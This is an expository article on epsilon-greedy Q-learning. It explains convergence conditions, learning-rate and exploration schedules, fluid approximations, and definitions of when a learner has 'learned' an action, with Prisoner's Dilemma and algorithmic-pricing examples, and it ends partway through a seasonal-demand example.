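# Epsilon-greedy exploration and the limit behaviour of Q-learners: when an agent learns an action it does not always play

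## Q-learning, epsilon-greedy choice and the question of limits

Q-learning is a method for a computer program to learn from experience which action yields the highest payoff. Chris Watkins introduced it in 1989, and it is now a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical payoff and adjusts its later choices. The agent starts with no knowledge of how its surroundings produce payoffs. For each action it keeps a Q-value, a running estimate of the long-run payoff from taking that action, which it revises each time it takes the action.

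An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never discover that one of its low estimates was wrong. Q-learners therefore usually make some choices at random. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. If ε stays fixed, the random choices never stop, so the agent's behaviour keeps varying even if its estimates settle. It is then unclear what "the agent converged to this action" should mean.

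The answer matters to economists because firms increasingly leave pricing to algorithms, and in simulations simple Q-learners often end up charging more than the competitive price. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, report that some researchers regard these high prices as a stable long-run outcome, while others think the algorithms explored too little to learn properly. Choosing between these views requires knowing where a learner ends up if it keeps exploring.

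### The update

In its general form Q-learning keeps a separate Q-value for every action in every state, a state being whatever the agent observes about its situation before it acts. Much of the economic theory strips this down to a single state. Such an agent carries nothing over from past rounds except its Q-values, and Xu and Zhao call it "memoryless". After playing action a and receiving payoff r, the agent changes that action's Q-value by the rule

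Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r + γ · max Q − Q(a) ]

and leaves every other Q-value as it was.

Here max Q is the agent's highest current Q-value across all actions. The target of the update, r + γ · max Q, is the payoff just received plus γ times an estimate of the payoffs that will follow if the agent plays its best-looking action from the next round on. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, is the weight on those future payoffs. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the old Q-value and the target that one update closes. When α is small, estimates change slowly and old experience affects them for a long time.

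For example, an agent might have Q-values of 30 for action C and 28 for action D, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the settings that Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) used for their simulations in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. The agent plays C and receives 3.6. The target is 3.6 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.6, so Q(C) rises by a twentieth of the 0.6 gap, to 30.03. Q(D) stays at 28. In the next round the agent happens to try D and receives 3.8. The target is 3.8 + 0.9 × 30.03, or about 30.83, and Q(D) moves a twentieth of the way there, to about 28.14.

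The future part of D's target came from C's Q-value. In effect, the update estimates the value of playing D for one round and then returning to the action that looks best. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call Q-learning an off-policy method because its target uses a hypothetical next action, which may differ from the one the agent takes. A Q-learner's estimates therefore leave out any reward it loses through its own future random choices.

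The Q-values in the example are large compared with the payoffs because they include discounted payoffs from all future rounds. If one action kept the highest Q-value and gave a payoff of r in every round, its Q-value would stop changing once Q = r + γQ, which gives Q = r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is ten times the payoff, so a steady payoff of 3.6 gives a Q-value of 36.

### Choosing an action

The update rule does not specify how the agent picks its actions. Under epsilon-greedy choice, the agent plays the greedy action, the one with the highest current Q-value, with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the actions, including the greedy one. With n actions, the greedy one therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/n, and each of the others has ε/n. With two actions, these become 1 − ε/2 and ε/2. Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009), in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent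 Q-learning with ε-greedy Exploration*, give the example of ε = 0.2, where the greedy action has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. In the two-action case, ε is twice the probability of playing the non-greedy action, though it is easy to mistake it for that probability.

These probabilities depend only on the ranking of the Q-values, so an action that leads by 0.01 is played as often as one that leads by 10. However much the Q-values drift, the probabilities stay the same until a different action takes the lead, and then they change abruptly. In Boltzmann exploration, an alternative method, the probabilities depend on the sizes of the Q-values and change gradually with them.

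Many of the pricing simulations let ε shrink towards zero so that the agents' actions can eventually settle. Singh and colleagues describe the trade-off. With decaying exploration, the actions may converge to the best ones, but the agent adapts more and more slowly. An agent that keeps exploring stays adaptable, but its actions never converge in the ordinary sense. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, think persistent exploration is the realistic case for pricing, because demand is unlikely to stay constant over long horizons and an algorithm that has stopped exploring cannot adapt to the changes. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, add that continued exploration can influence which outcomes a group of learners reaches, as well as collecting data.

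### A Prisoner's Dilemma with one parameter

The standard test bed for these learners is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Banchio and Mantegazza use a version with a single parameter, g, which lies between 1 and 2. Alice and Bob each start a round with 2 dollars. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to invest the money in a common pool (cooperate, C) or keep it (defect, D). The pool grows by a factor of g, and the two split it equally, whether or not both paid in.

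If both invest, the pool of 4 dollars becomes 4g and each takes 2g. If only one does, the pool of 2 dollars becomes 2g and each takes g, but the defector also still has the original 2 dollars. If neither invests, each keeps 2. Alice's payoffs are therefore:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice cooperates | 2g | g |
| Alice defects | 2 + g | 2 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 2 + g by defecting and 2g by cooperating, so defecting earns her 2 − g more. The difference is also 2 − g if Bob defects. Since g is below 2, this difference is always positive, so defection is the dominant strategy and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone). But since g is above 1, each player gets more from mutual cooperation (2g) than from mutual defection (2). In the pricing story, cooperating means holding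 a high price and defecting means undercutting the rival.

The rows of the table also show that Bob's cooperation adds exactly g to Alice's payoff, whatever she does. With g = 1.8, her own choice changes her payoff by 0.2 and his changes it by 1.8. A learner therefore has to detect a small difference between the payoffs of its two actions while the other player's choices shift both payoffs by nine times that difference.

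### Payoffs that move

Convergence results for reinforcement learning typically assume a stationary environment, in which the payoff distribution for each action in each state does not change over time. Randomness alone does not violate this assumption. Suppose that g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, and that Bob's greedy action is always C. Bob then defects by accident in one round out of twenty. Alice's payoff from cooperating is sometimes 3.6 and sometimes 1.8, but its expected value is 3.51 in every round. Her expected payoff from defecting is likewise constant, at 3.71.

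But Bob is also learning. If his Q-value for D overtakes his Q-value for C, he starts defecting in nineteen rounds out of twenty. Alice's averages then drop at once to 1.89 for cooperating and 2.09 for defecting, although the rules of the game have not changed. Both averages fall by 1.62, or g(1 − ε), which is about eight times the difference between them. This change over time in the distribution of an action's payoffs is called non-stationarity. In this game the distribution changes in jumps and is stationary in between, because an epsilon-greedy opponent responds only to the ranking of its Q-values.

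Gomes and Kowalczyk followed one such jump in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and with ε = 0.4. Their update has no future term, so Q-values move towards the average payoff. While the opponent mostly cooperated, one agent's Q-values climbed towards 4.2 for defecting and 2.4 for cooperating. Just after round 20, the opponent's ranking of the two actions flipped, and the agent's Q-values began to move towards 1.8 and 0.6. Their equations predicted this turn, and the median Q-values over 5,000 simulated learning runs showed it too. The turn was smoother in the medians because the flip happened by chance a little earlier in some runs and later in others.

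This is called the moving target problem in the multi-agent literature. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best reply while the other player always plays rock, but not once that player learns to play something else. The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier in one respect, because the best reply never changes. Defecting is better by 2 − g in every round, before and after Bob's switch, but the switch changes the payoffs of both actions. That would be harmless if Alice compared the two actions at the same moment, but her Q-values for C and D rest on payoffs from different rounds, in which Bob may have behaved differently.

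A plain Q-learner cannot account for this. It estimates the value of Alice's action as if the payoff depended only on her choice, which is why Banchio and Mantegazza call Q-learning misspecified when it plays a game. If Bob's strategy were fixed, the learner would converge on the best response to it, under suitable conditions on exploration and the learning rate. There is no such general guarantee when both players learn. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) make the broader point that most of what is known about a single learner no longer holds when several agents learn at once. They rank the possible remedies by sophistication, from ignoring the other agents to modelling how those agents reason. Learners that ignore the others treat changes in their behaviour as random noise.

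### Three questions inside one

Someone who asks whether Alice's algorithm "converges to defection" could be asking whether her Q-value for D approaches D's true value, whether D has the highest Q-value from some time onwards, or how often she plays D. With a fixed ε, these questions can have quite different answers.

If Bob's greedy action is again permanently C, and Alice's learning rate is small enough for the noise in her payoffs to average out, her Q-value for D ends up near 3.71/(1 − 0.9) = 37.1. Her Q-value for C ends up near 3.51 + 0.9 × 37.1 = 36.9, which is lower by exactly 2 − g. She has correctly learned the values of both actions and ranks D higher. Yet she still plays C in 5 per cent of all rounds because of exploration, so she would never count as having learned D under a criterion that requires her to reach a point after which she never switches back to C.

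A ranking can also become permanent while one of the Q-values is wrong. Suppose neither player explores and both cooperate in every round, with Alice's Q-values at 36 for C and 30 for D. One round of D followed by a return to C would be worth 3.8 + 0.9 × 36 = 36.2, but she never plays D, so its Q-value stays at 30 and C always ranks highest. Xu and Zhao prove that in a class of games including the Prisoner's Dilemma, two learners without exploration can remain stuck in this way at any pair of identical actions, given the right starting Q-values.

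Banchio and Mantegazza say that an agent learns an action if that action's Q-value is always the highest, or tied for highest, in the limit. They define learning by Q-values because an epsilon-greedy agent keeps playing inferior actions even after its estimates have settled. They note that an agent can therefore learn an action without playing it in every round.

Their simulations, however, use looser measures, which also differ from one another. One chart is based on how often the agents defect, and a run counts as having learned mutual defection when both agents defect together in more than half of the rounds. Another is based on how the agents rank the actions, and shows the share of the last 20,000 of 100,000 rounds in which Q(C) is at least as high as Q(D). Suppose that two agents with ε = 0.1 both ranked D first in 60 per cent of rounds and both ranked C first in the rest, switching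 back and forth indefinitely. They would defect together in about 54 per cent of rounds and so pass the frequency test, although neither would have learned D under the formal definition.

When rankings keep changing like this, the question of frequency may be the only one of the three with a useful answer. Meylahn and Schäfer take this view of learners that explore forever at a constant learning rate. They measure the fraction of time play spends in cooperation rather than asking whether it converges there, partly because the harm from a high price depends on how long customers have to pay it.

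## Learning the value of a rarely tried action when payoffs are stationary

As long as Bob's greedy action stays C, Alice's payoffs are stationary, averaging 3.51 for cooperating and 3.71 for defecting. Suppose she starts out wrongly ranking C above D. Her Q-value for C is 35.1, the value it settles at while C is her greedy action, and her Q-value for D is 30. One round of D followed by a return to C is worth 3.71 + 0.9 × 35.1, or about 35.3. D should therefore rank first, but Alice plays it only when she explores.

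With α = 0.05, each try of D closes a twentieth of the remaining gap. If we ignore noise, Q(D) exceeds 35.1 after 64 tries. At ε = 0.1 Alice tries D about once in 20 rounds, so this takes around 1,300 rounds.

Whether such a correction is certain depends on how often she tries D and how far her estimate moves each time. The classical theorems cover both for Markov decision processes, where the odds of each payoff and each next state depend only on the current state and action. Alice's problem is a Markov decision process with one state, as long as Bob does not change how he plays.

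### Trying the action often enough

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, say that the most important condition of their convergence theorem is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. They note that no method could guarantee finding the best policy (the best rule for choosing an action in each state) under a weaker condition. Payoffs are noisy, so any finite number of them can give a wrong estimate of an action's value.

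A fixed ε meets this condition in a one-state problem. If ε shrinks over time, whether the condition holds depends on the sum of the exploration rates. With two actions, Alice tries D through exploration in round t with probability ε_t/2, so her expected number of exploratory tries is half the sum of all the ε_t. If the sum is finite, she makes only finitely many such tries. If it is infinite, she makes infinitely many with probability 1. This follows from the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, which applies because her exploratory draws are independent from round to round and the probabilities of drawing D sum to infinity.

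If ε_t = 1/t², the exploration rates sum to about 1.64, so Alice can expect 0.82 exploratory tries of D over all time, 0.5 of them in the first round. As long as C keeps its lead, she has a 36 per cent chance of never trying D. If ε_t = 1/t, the sum is infinite and she keeps trying D, though very rarely. She can expect about 7 tries in the first million rounds and 14 in the first trillion. The 64 tries she needs at α = 0.05 would take more than 10⁵⁵ rounds.

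With several states, the tries are no longer independent, because the agent's earlier choices affect when it next visits a state. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended version of the lemma, in which the probabilities of the tries, each conditional on everything that has happened before, must sum to infinity. They show that an exploration rate of c/n(s), where c is a constant between 0 and 1 and n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, shrinks slowly enough to meet this condition.

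### Moving the estimate far enough

Each update with learning rate α leaves a share 1 − α of the old error in place. After many tries, the remaining share of the initial error is the product of these factors, and for learning rates below 1 it goes to zero only if the learning rates sum to infinity. But if the learning rates stay large, noise in each new payoff keeps moving the estimate. Watkins and Dayan therefore also require that the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum.

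Both sums run only over the rounds in which the agent tries the action. A learning rate of 1/N, where N counts the tries of that action in that state, satisfies both requirements. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) uses a rate that declines more slowly in an epsilon-greedy algorithm for symmetric games. The rate is N^(−ω) with ω between 1/2 and 1, where N counts the updates of that Q-value. These rates sum to infinity because ω is below 1, and their squares have a finite sum because 2ω is above 1.

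Alice can fail to learn the value of D if her learning rate depends on the round number. Let α_t = 1/t and ε_t = 1/t, where t is the number of the round. Over all rounds, the learning rates sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The exploration rates also sum to infinity, so Alice never stops trying D. But her tries become so rare that the steps shrink too much between them for later tries to matter. In round t she tries D with probability 1/(2t) and then moves her estimate by a fraction 1/t of the error, so the expected total of the learning rates applied to D is half the sum of 1/t², or 0.82 again.

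In half of all runs Alice tries D in the first round, where α is 1 and a single noisy target replaces the old estimate. In the other half, an average of 72 per cent of her initial error is never corrected. That error was 5.3, so Q(D) settles at about 31.5 on average and Q(C) stays higher. Singh and colleagues write as if trying an action infinitely often were the same as giving it learning rates that sum to infinity. An infinite sum does require infinitely many tries, but this example shows that an action can be tried infinitely often while its learning rates have a finite sum.

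With a fixed ε, learning rates of 1/t work in the limit, because they sum to infinity and D's updates receive a constant fraction of that sum. But convergence is slow. At ε = 0.1 the remaining error shrinks roughly as t^(−0.05), so halving it takes more than half a million rounds.

### The theorems of 1992 and 1994

Under these conditions, and with bounded payoffs, Watkins and Dayan proved that every Q-value converges with probability 1 to its optimal value, which is the value of taking the action once and then following the best policy. Their proof represents the agent's history as a deck of cards, with one card per experience and the newest on top. To find out what an action yields in a given state, a player searches down the deck for a card on which the agent took that action in that state. The player accepts the card with probability equal to the learning rate used at the time, and otherwise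 keeps searching. The bottom card holds the agent's initial guess.

The agent's current Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the probabilities in the game approach the real ones, and the search almost never reaches the bottom card. A rarely tried action is a problem because only cards for that action count, however thick the deck is.

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, found that the 1992 proof implicitly treats each action's learning rates as fixed in advance, with a rate of zero in rounds when the agent does something else. This rules out an agent whose past payoffs influence what it tries next, such as an epsilon-greedy agent. Tsitsiklis gave a new proof that allows the choice of action to depend on the whole past, but not on future noise.

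His argument repeatedly shrinks a bound on the errors in the Q-values. Suppose that from some time on no Q-value is wrong by more than B. The future part of each target is then wrong by at most γB, so the error in every Q-value eventually falls to γB or only slightly more. Once all the errors are that small, the same reasoning applies to the smaller bound, and repeating it brings the bound down to zero. Each step has to wait for the Q-value of the least-tried action, so that action limits how fast the bound shrinks for every action.

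This argument does not require exploration to fade. If Alice keeps ε at 0.1 forever and lets her learning rates decline properly, her Q-values converge to 37.1 for D and 36.9 for C, and her ranking of the two becomes permanent at some finite time. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) points out in an appendix that the greedy choice is certain to be optimal once the largest error is small enough relative to the gap between the best and second-best actions. The threshold is half the gap, which is 0.1 for Alice.

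The agent's play never settles, because a fixed ε keeps it exploring. In the goal-reaching tasks of *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), the greedy policy becomes exactly optimal after a finite time, but the value of the epsilon-greedy policy that the agent follows stays a fixed distance below the optimum.

### Fading exploration, persistent exploration and SARSA

For play to converge too, exploration has to fade, but not too quickly. Singh and colleagues call a policy GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it tries every action infinitely often in each state it keeps visiting and its probability of playing a non-greedy action goes to zero. Epsilon-greedy choice with rate c/n(s) is GLIE. A Q-learner that explores this way converges to both the optimal values and the optimal policy.

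For some other algorithms, the values converge to different limits depending on whether exploration fades. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces γ · max Q in the target with γ times the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. If that action is exploratory, its lower value enters the target. Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA converges to the optimal values under a GLIE policy. Under persistent epsilon-greedy exploration, it converges instead to the values of the best policy among those that must keep exploring at the given rate.

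In Alice's problem the difference is small. Once D is the greedy action, exploration at ε = 0.1 lowers her average payoff only from 3.71 to 3.70. SARSA gives Q-values of 37.01 for D and 36.81 for C, each 0.09 below the Q-learning value. The gap between the actions remains 0.2 because, with a single state, future exploration lowers both values by the same amount.

With several states, an action can lead to a state where exploring is dangerous. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state problem in which moving right brings the agent to a state with one bad action. Without exploration, moving right is worth 75.8 and moving left 74.9. If the agent explores half of the time, it will often take the bad action by chance, and moving left becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6. SARSA would learn to move left. Q-learning would still rank right first, because it computes its target as if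 the agent will never explore again.

Which answer is more useful depends on whether the agent will stop exploring. Martucci and colleagues assume it will not, and their batch method uses Expected SARSA, which averages over the agent's possible next actions instead of using the one it takes.

Singh and colleagues concede that their result for persistent exploration is "somewhat self-contradictory". It requires learning rates that fall to zero, so in the limit the agent still explores but can no longer learn from what it finds. An agent that explores to keep adapting must also keep its learning rate above zero.

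### A constant learning rate

With a constant α, the learning rates sum to infinity at every action that the agent keeps trying, so the initial guess fades completely. But their squares sum to infinity too, and the noise never averages out. The size of the remaining fluctuation is easy to work out with a single state and no discounting. Each try replaces Q by (1 − α)Q + αr. If V is the long-run variance of Q and σ² that of the payoff r, then V must equal (1 − α)²V + α²σ², which gives

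V = ασ² / (2 − α).

Bob's accidental defections lower Alice's payoff by 1.8 in one round out of twenty, so σ² is about 0.154. At α = 0.05, the standard deviation of each Q-value is then 0.063, counting only the rounds in which that action is played. Two independent estimates with means 0.2 apart will usually be in the right order, but a few accidental defections close together can reverse them. The reversal may then last for a while, because the action with the lower estimate is played less often and its Q-value is therefore updated less often.

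Discounting makes this worse because the leading action's Q-value enters its own target, so its errors fade more slowly and accumulate. With γ = 0.9 and D leading, the standard deviation of Q(D) is about 0.2, as large as the gap between the two actions. Alice updates Q(C) only once in 20 rounds, so it cannot follow these swings closely. Close rankings therefore keep flipping, even though the environment doesn't change. If g were 1.2 instead of 1.8, the gap would be 0.8 and flips would be much rarer.

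The general results have the same form. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves that under synchronous updating, in which the learner updates all its Q-values in every round, the Q-values converge in distribution for any constant α up to 1. The probability of finding them in a given range settles down, but the Q-values themselves keep moving. According to *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024), they oscillate around a mean that is slightly wrong, by an amount roughly proportional to α. Averaging the Q-values over time smooths out the oscillation but leaves this bias.

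### How long it takes

A smaller α would reduce the noise, at the price of slower learning, and a rarely tried action pays most of that price. Gomes and Kowalczyk derived the rate for an update without a future term. If the agent plays an action with a constant probability x, the expected error of its Q-value shrinks as e^(−xαt). The error thus falls to 37 per cent of its starting size (a factor of 1/e) in 1/(xα) rounds. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 this gives:

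| Action | Probability of play | Rounds until 37% of the error is left | Rounds until 1% is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, two actions in all | 0.95 | 21 | 97 |
| Non-greedy, two actions in all | 0.05 | 400 | 1,840 |
| Non-greedy, 100 actions in all | 0.001 | 20,000 | 92,000 |

Doubling ε halves the learning times for the non-greedy actions, but the agent plays worse actions twice as often. Doubling α halves all the learning times and roughly doubles the variance of the estimates.

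The calculation assumes a fixed target. With discounting, the greedy action's target moves with its own Q-value, and each update removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the error. At γ = 0.9 the greedy action needs about 210 rounds instead of 21. The non-greedy action still needs 400 rounds once the greedy action's Q-value has settled, so discounting narrows the difference in speed from a factor of 19 to about 2. When the opponent is also learning, unequal speeds can change which action looks better.

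Recent work replaces these rough times with guarantees. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, studied constant learning rates for an agent that gathers data with a fixed policy and whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. To bring every Q-value within a distance d of its true value, with high probability, it is enough to play for about

1 / [ μ (1 − γ)⁴ d² ] + h

rounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here μ is the long-run frequency of the rarest combination of state and action. The term h is a hitting time, the longest expected wait to get from one such combination to another when the process runs backwards.

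In a one-state problem with ε = 0.1, a fixed ranking and two actions, μ is 0.05 and h is 20. With 100 actions, μ is 0.001 and h is 1,000, so both terms grow by a factor of 50, just as the decay times did. Peng also proved a lower bound that matches the formula up to logarithmic factors over certain ranges of the parameters. The dependence on the rarest action therefore comes from Q-learning itself, not from a loose proof. For the hitting-time term, the lower bound holds however the agent adjusts its learning rate from past data, because no learning rate can make up for not having tried an action.

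An epsilon-greedy agent's policy changes whenever its ranking of actions does. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, bounded the error of a learner whose policy depends on its Q-values. With constant α and ε, the initial mean squared error shrinks geometrically, leaving a remainder roughly proportional to α. The guaranteed rate is proportional to α(ε/n)^r, where n is the number of actions and r is a number of moves within which the agent can get from any state to any other. If r is 3, halving ε cuts the guaranteed rate to an eighth. In their simulations, such a learner converged more slowly than one that gathered data with a fixed policy.

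Nanda and Chen analysed an agent that picks at random with probability ε and otherwise uses Boltzmann exploration, rather than exact epsilon-greedy choice. Lowering the Boltzmann temperature, which controls how strongly the agent favours the higher Q-value, brings the rule arbitrarily close to epsilon-greedy. But one of the constants in the bound grows without limit as the temperature falls, and they left the exact case to future work. The obstacle is that the epsilon-greedy probabilities jump when two Q-values cross.

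Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, smoothed the rule in the same way but let exploration fade. They proved that the Q-values converge with probability 1. They also proved a bound on the regret, the total payoff the agent loses over N rounds compared with optimal play, that grows at a rate close to N^0.9. The average loss per round therefore goes to zero, but halving the bound on that average takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Algorithms that add a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions have regret bounds that grow only as the square root of N.

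With a fixed ε, the average loss does not go to zero. Even after Alice permanently ranks D first, her exploratory cooperation still lowers her payoff by an average of 0.01 per round.

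## What it means to learn an action: forward limit sets, rankings and play

Banchio and Mantegazza assume a constant learning rate, under which noise keeps reversing Alice's ranking of her two actions even while Bob's behaviour stays the same. They have to remove this noise before they can define learning by a permanent ranking, so they take the limit of very small and very frequent updates, which they call a fluid approximation.

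### A smooth path in place of random updates

The construction first places the rounds at random times, on average one per unit of time. It then speeds up the clock to n rounds per unit of time and divides every update by n. The expected change per unit of time stays the same, but the noise shrinks, because n independent updates of 1/n the size have a combined variance of only 1/n of the original. As n grows, the Q-values approach the solution of a differential equation. For an epsilon-greedy Q-learner it is

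dQ(a)/dt = α · p(a) · [ r̄(a) + γ · max Q − Q(a) ].

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent plays action a, and r̄(a) is the expected payoff from a, given how the other agents currently behave. The bracket is the expected gap between the target and the estimate. The factor p(a) appears because the agent updates a Q-value only when it plays that action.

Take Alice again, with Bob's greedy action fixed at C, g = 1.8, ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. She starts with Q-values of 35.1 for C and 30 for D. While C leads, Q(C) stays at 35.1 and

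Q(D) = 35.3 − 5.3e^(−0.0025t).

Q(D) catches up with Q(C) at t ≈ 1,310, close to the earlier estimate of around 1,300 rounds. Alice then plays D 19 times as often as before. Q(D) rises towards 37.1 while Q(C) rises more slowly towards 36.9, and Q(D) remains higher from then on.

Theorem 1 in Banchio and Mantegazza's paper makes the approximation precise. For any finite time T and any margin of error, the probability that the Q-values stray from the solution by more than that margin at any moment up to T goes to zero as n grows. The proof applies Kurtz's 1970 law of large numbers for random processes. Banchio and Mantegazza expect the approximation to suit online markets, where algorithms make decisions very often and each decision has little effect.

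The restriction to a finite T matters for any claim about permanence. Dividing the updates by n is equivalent to using a learning rate of α/n. At n = 100, the standard deviation of Alice's Q(D) falls from about 0.2 to about 0.02. Reversals become very rare but never impossible, because with any positive learning rate Bob will eventually defect by accident enough times in a row to push Q(D) below Q(C). Only the fluid path has a permanent ranking. Whether that path describes a random learner well over unlimited time is disputed, and Xu and Zhao count the vanishing learning rate among the limiting cases that such theories rely on.

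Theorem 1 also applies only while the path stays in a region where no agent's greedy action changes. With two players and two actions each, there are four such regions. The playing probabilities jump at the switching surfaces between them, and so does the right-hand side of the equation. Alice's path crosses a switching surface at t ≈ 1,310. The equations on both sides carry the path in the same direction, so the two solutions can be joined there.

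The difficult case is a surface that the path moves towards from both sides. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) gives a minimal example. A number decreases when it is above zero and increases when it is zero or below, in steps that shrink over time. It settles at zero, yet the matching differential equation has no solution that starts at zero. The standard remedy, due to Filippov, is to allow any weighted average of the two velocities on the surface. In this example one such average is zero, so staying at zero becomes a solution. In other cases the path slides along the surface.

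Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a solution of this kind exists for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that a random learner follows it, which Theorem 1 does not cover. Other work partly addresses this question. *Remarks on Differential Inclusion Limits of Stochastic Approximation* (2023) gives conditions under which algorithms with discontinuous updates track a Filippov solution, and Gopalan and Thoppe prove a similar result for a variant of epsilon-greedy Q-learning with declining learning rates.

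### Converging on an action and learning it

Banchio and Mantegazza state their definitions for the fluid path. The orbit is the set of all points the path passes through from a given start. A point belongs to the forward limit set if the Q-values converge to it along some sequence of times going to infinity. Alice's orbit includes her starting values of 35.1 and 30, but her forward limit set contains only the point (36.9, 37.1), which her path approaches but never reaches. A steady state is a point at which the Q-values stop changing.

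An agent converges on an action if its Q-values converge to a steady state where that action has the highest Q-value. If several actions tie for the highest value, the agent converges on each of them, and Banchio and Mantegazza call the point a pseudo-steady state.

An agent learns an action if, from some time onward, that action's Q-value is always the highest or tied for highest. The definition doesn't require the Q-values to settle at a point, because some paths never do.

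Both definitions concern estimates because play never settles under a fixed ε. Banchio and Mantegazza add that an agent's choices depend directly on its Q-values, so the path of the Q-values is a good proxy for the path of play. This holds as long as one action has a strictly higher Q-value than the others. At a tie, the Q-values alone do not determine what the agent plays.

Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, uses "learning" in the same sense. He proves that if the opponent plays the same action in every round, a Q-learner that keeps exploring will, from some point on, value each best response at least as highly as any action that is not a best response. The result holds for the random learner itself at a constant learning rate, without a fluid approximation, because the payoffs have no noise when the opponent's action never changes. It does not cover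 Alice, because Bob sometimes defects by accident.

### Late times and limit points

Banchio and Mantegazza also give a definition that they describe as equivalent. Under this definition, an agent learns an action if that action has the highest or tied-highest Q-value at every point of the forward limit set. They do not prove the equivalence, and according to the argument below, which is not in their paper, the two definitions can differ when there are ties.

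If D is at least as high as every other action from time T onwards, then D is highest or tied at every limit point. This direction always holds, because the inequality is true along any sequence of later times and, by continuity, at the point to which the sequence converges.

The converse requires a bounded path. If the Q-values grew without limit, the forward limit set could be empty, and every action would then be "highest at every point" of it. The Q-values stay bounded when payoffs are bounded and γ is below 1 because, as Conjeaud points out, if the leading Q-value is above the largest payoff divided by 1 − γ, it falls when the agent updates it. A bounded path always has a nonempty and compact limit set. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) uses this fact for a different Q-learning equation.

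Suppose the path is bounded and D has the strictly highest Q-value at every limit point. If D did not eventually stay strictly highest, some other action would have a Q-value at least as high as D's at arbitrarily late times. Because the path is bounded, the Q-values would converge along some sequence of those times tending to infinity. At that limit point, the other action's Q-value would be at least as high as D's, which contradicts the assumption. So D is strictly highest from some time on, and the agent has learned it.

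Without strictness the converse fails. Let one Q-value be −e^(−t) and the other 0. The first is lower at every moment, but the only limit point is (0, 0), where the two are tied. An ordinary Q-learner produces this pattern when two actions pay exactly the same. If C and D both pay 3.6 in every round and the agent starts with Q-values of 36 and 30, then Q(C) stays at 36 and

Q(D) = 36 − 6e^(−0.0025t).

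The agent learns D under the limit-set version, although it always ranks D below C and plays D only when exploring. It learns only C under the late-times version.

A cycle that touches a switching surface causes a similar problem. If C's lead over D is 1 + cos t − e^(−t), then C is highest or tied at every limit point. But D still takes the lead once per cycle, for a shorter time each cycle, so the late-times condition fails for both actions.

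The late-times version is therefore the safer definition of a learned action. The discrepancy matters little for Banchio and Mantegazza's own results. The actions tie exactly on a sliding path, so both versions hold for both actions. In their theorem about agents that update all actions at the same speed, they prove the late-times version directly.

### What the limit set reveals about the greedy action

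When the forward limit set is a single point at which one Q-value is strictly the largest, as in Alice's case, converging on an action is equivalent to learning it, because the greedy action stays the same from some time onward.

An agent can learn two actions at once at a single point where they are tied, as in the tied state that Banchio and Mantegazza find in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the path slides into such a point and rests there, each action is greedy for part of the time, and the greedy share τ is the weight at which the movements from the two sides cancel. Suppose that D's value rises relative to C's at a rate of 1 while C is greedy and falls at a rate of 3 while D is greedy. C must then be greedy three quarters of the time. The agent's tie-breaking rule does not affect this share, even if it picks each tied action with equal probability. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*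 (2026) likewise interprets the weight as the fraction of time that cooperation is greedy.

A random learner that rests at such a tie switches back and forth. Gopalan and Thoppe ran a learner three times from the same starting point, computing its Q-values from a few shared parameters. One run reached the best policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third ended up alternating between two poor policies. They attribute this kind of alternation to sliding. In the fluid limit, both alternating choices can count as learned, even though the random learner never permanently ranks either first.

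If the limit set is a cycle on which the greedy action changes, the agent learns nothing in the formal sense, but it doesn't necessarily perform badly. For example, a seller might have two prices and face seasonal demand. The high price earns 3 per round in summer and 1 in winter, while the low price earns 1 in summer and 3 in winter. Each season lasts 500 rounds. The seller's algorithm uses α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, with no future term.

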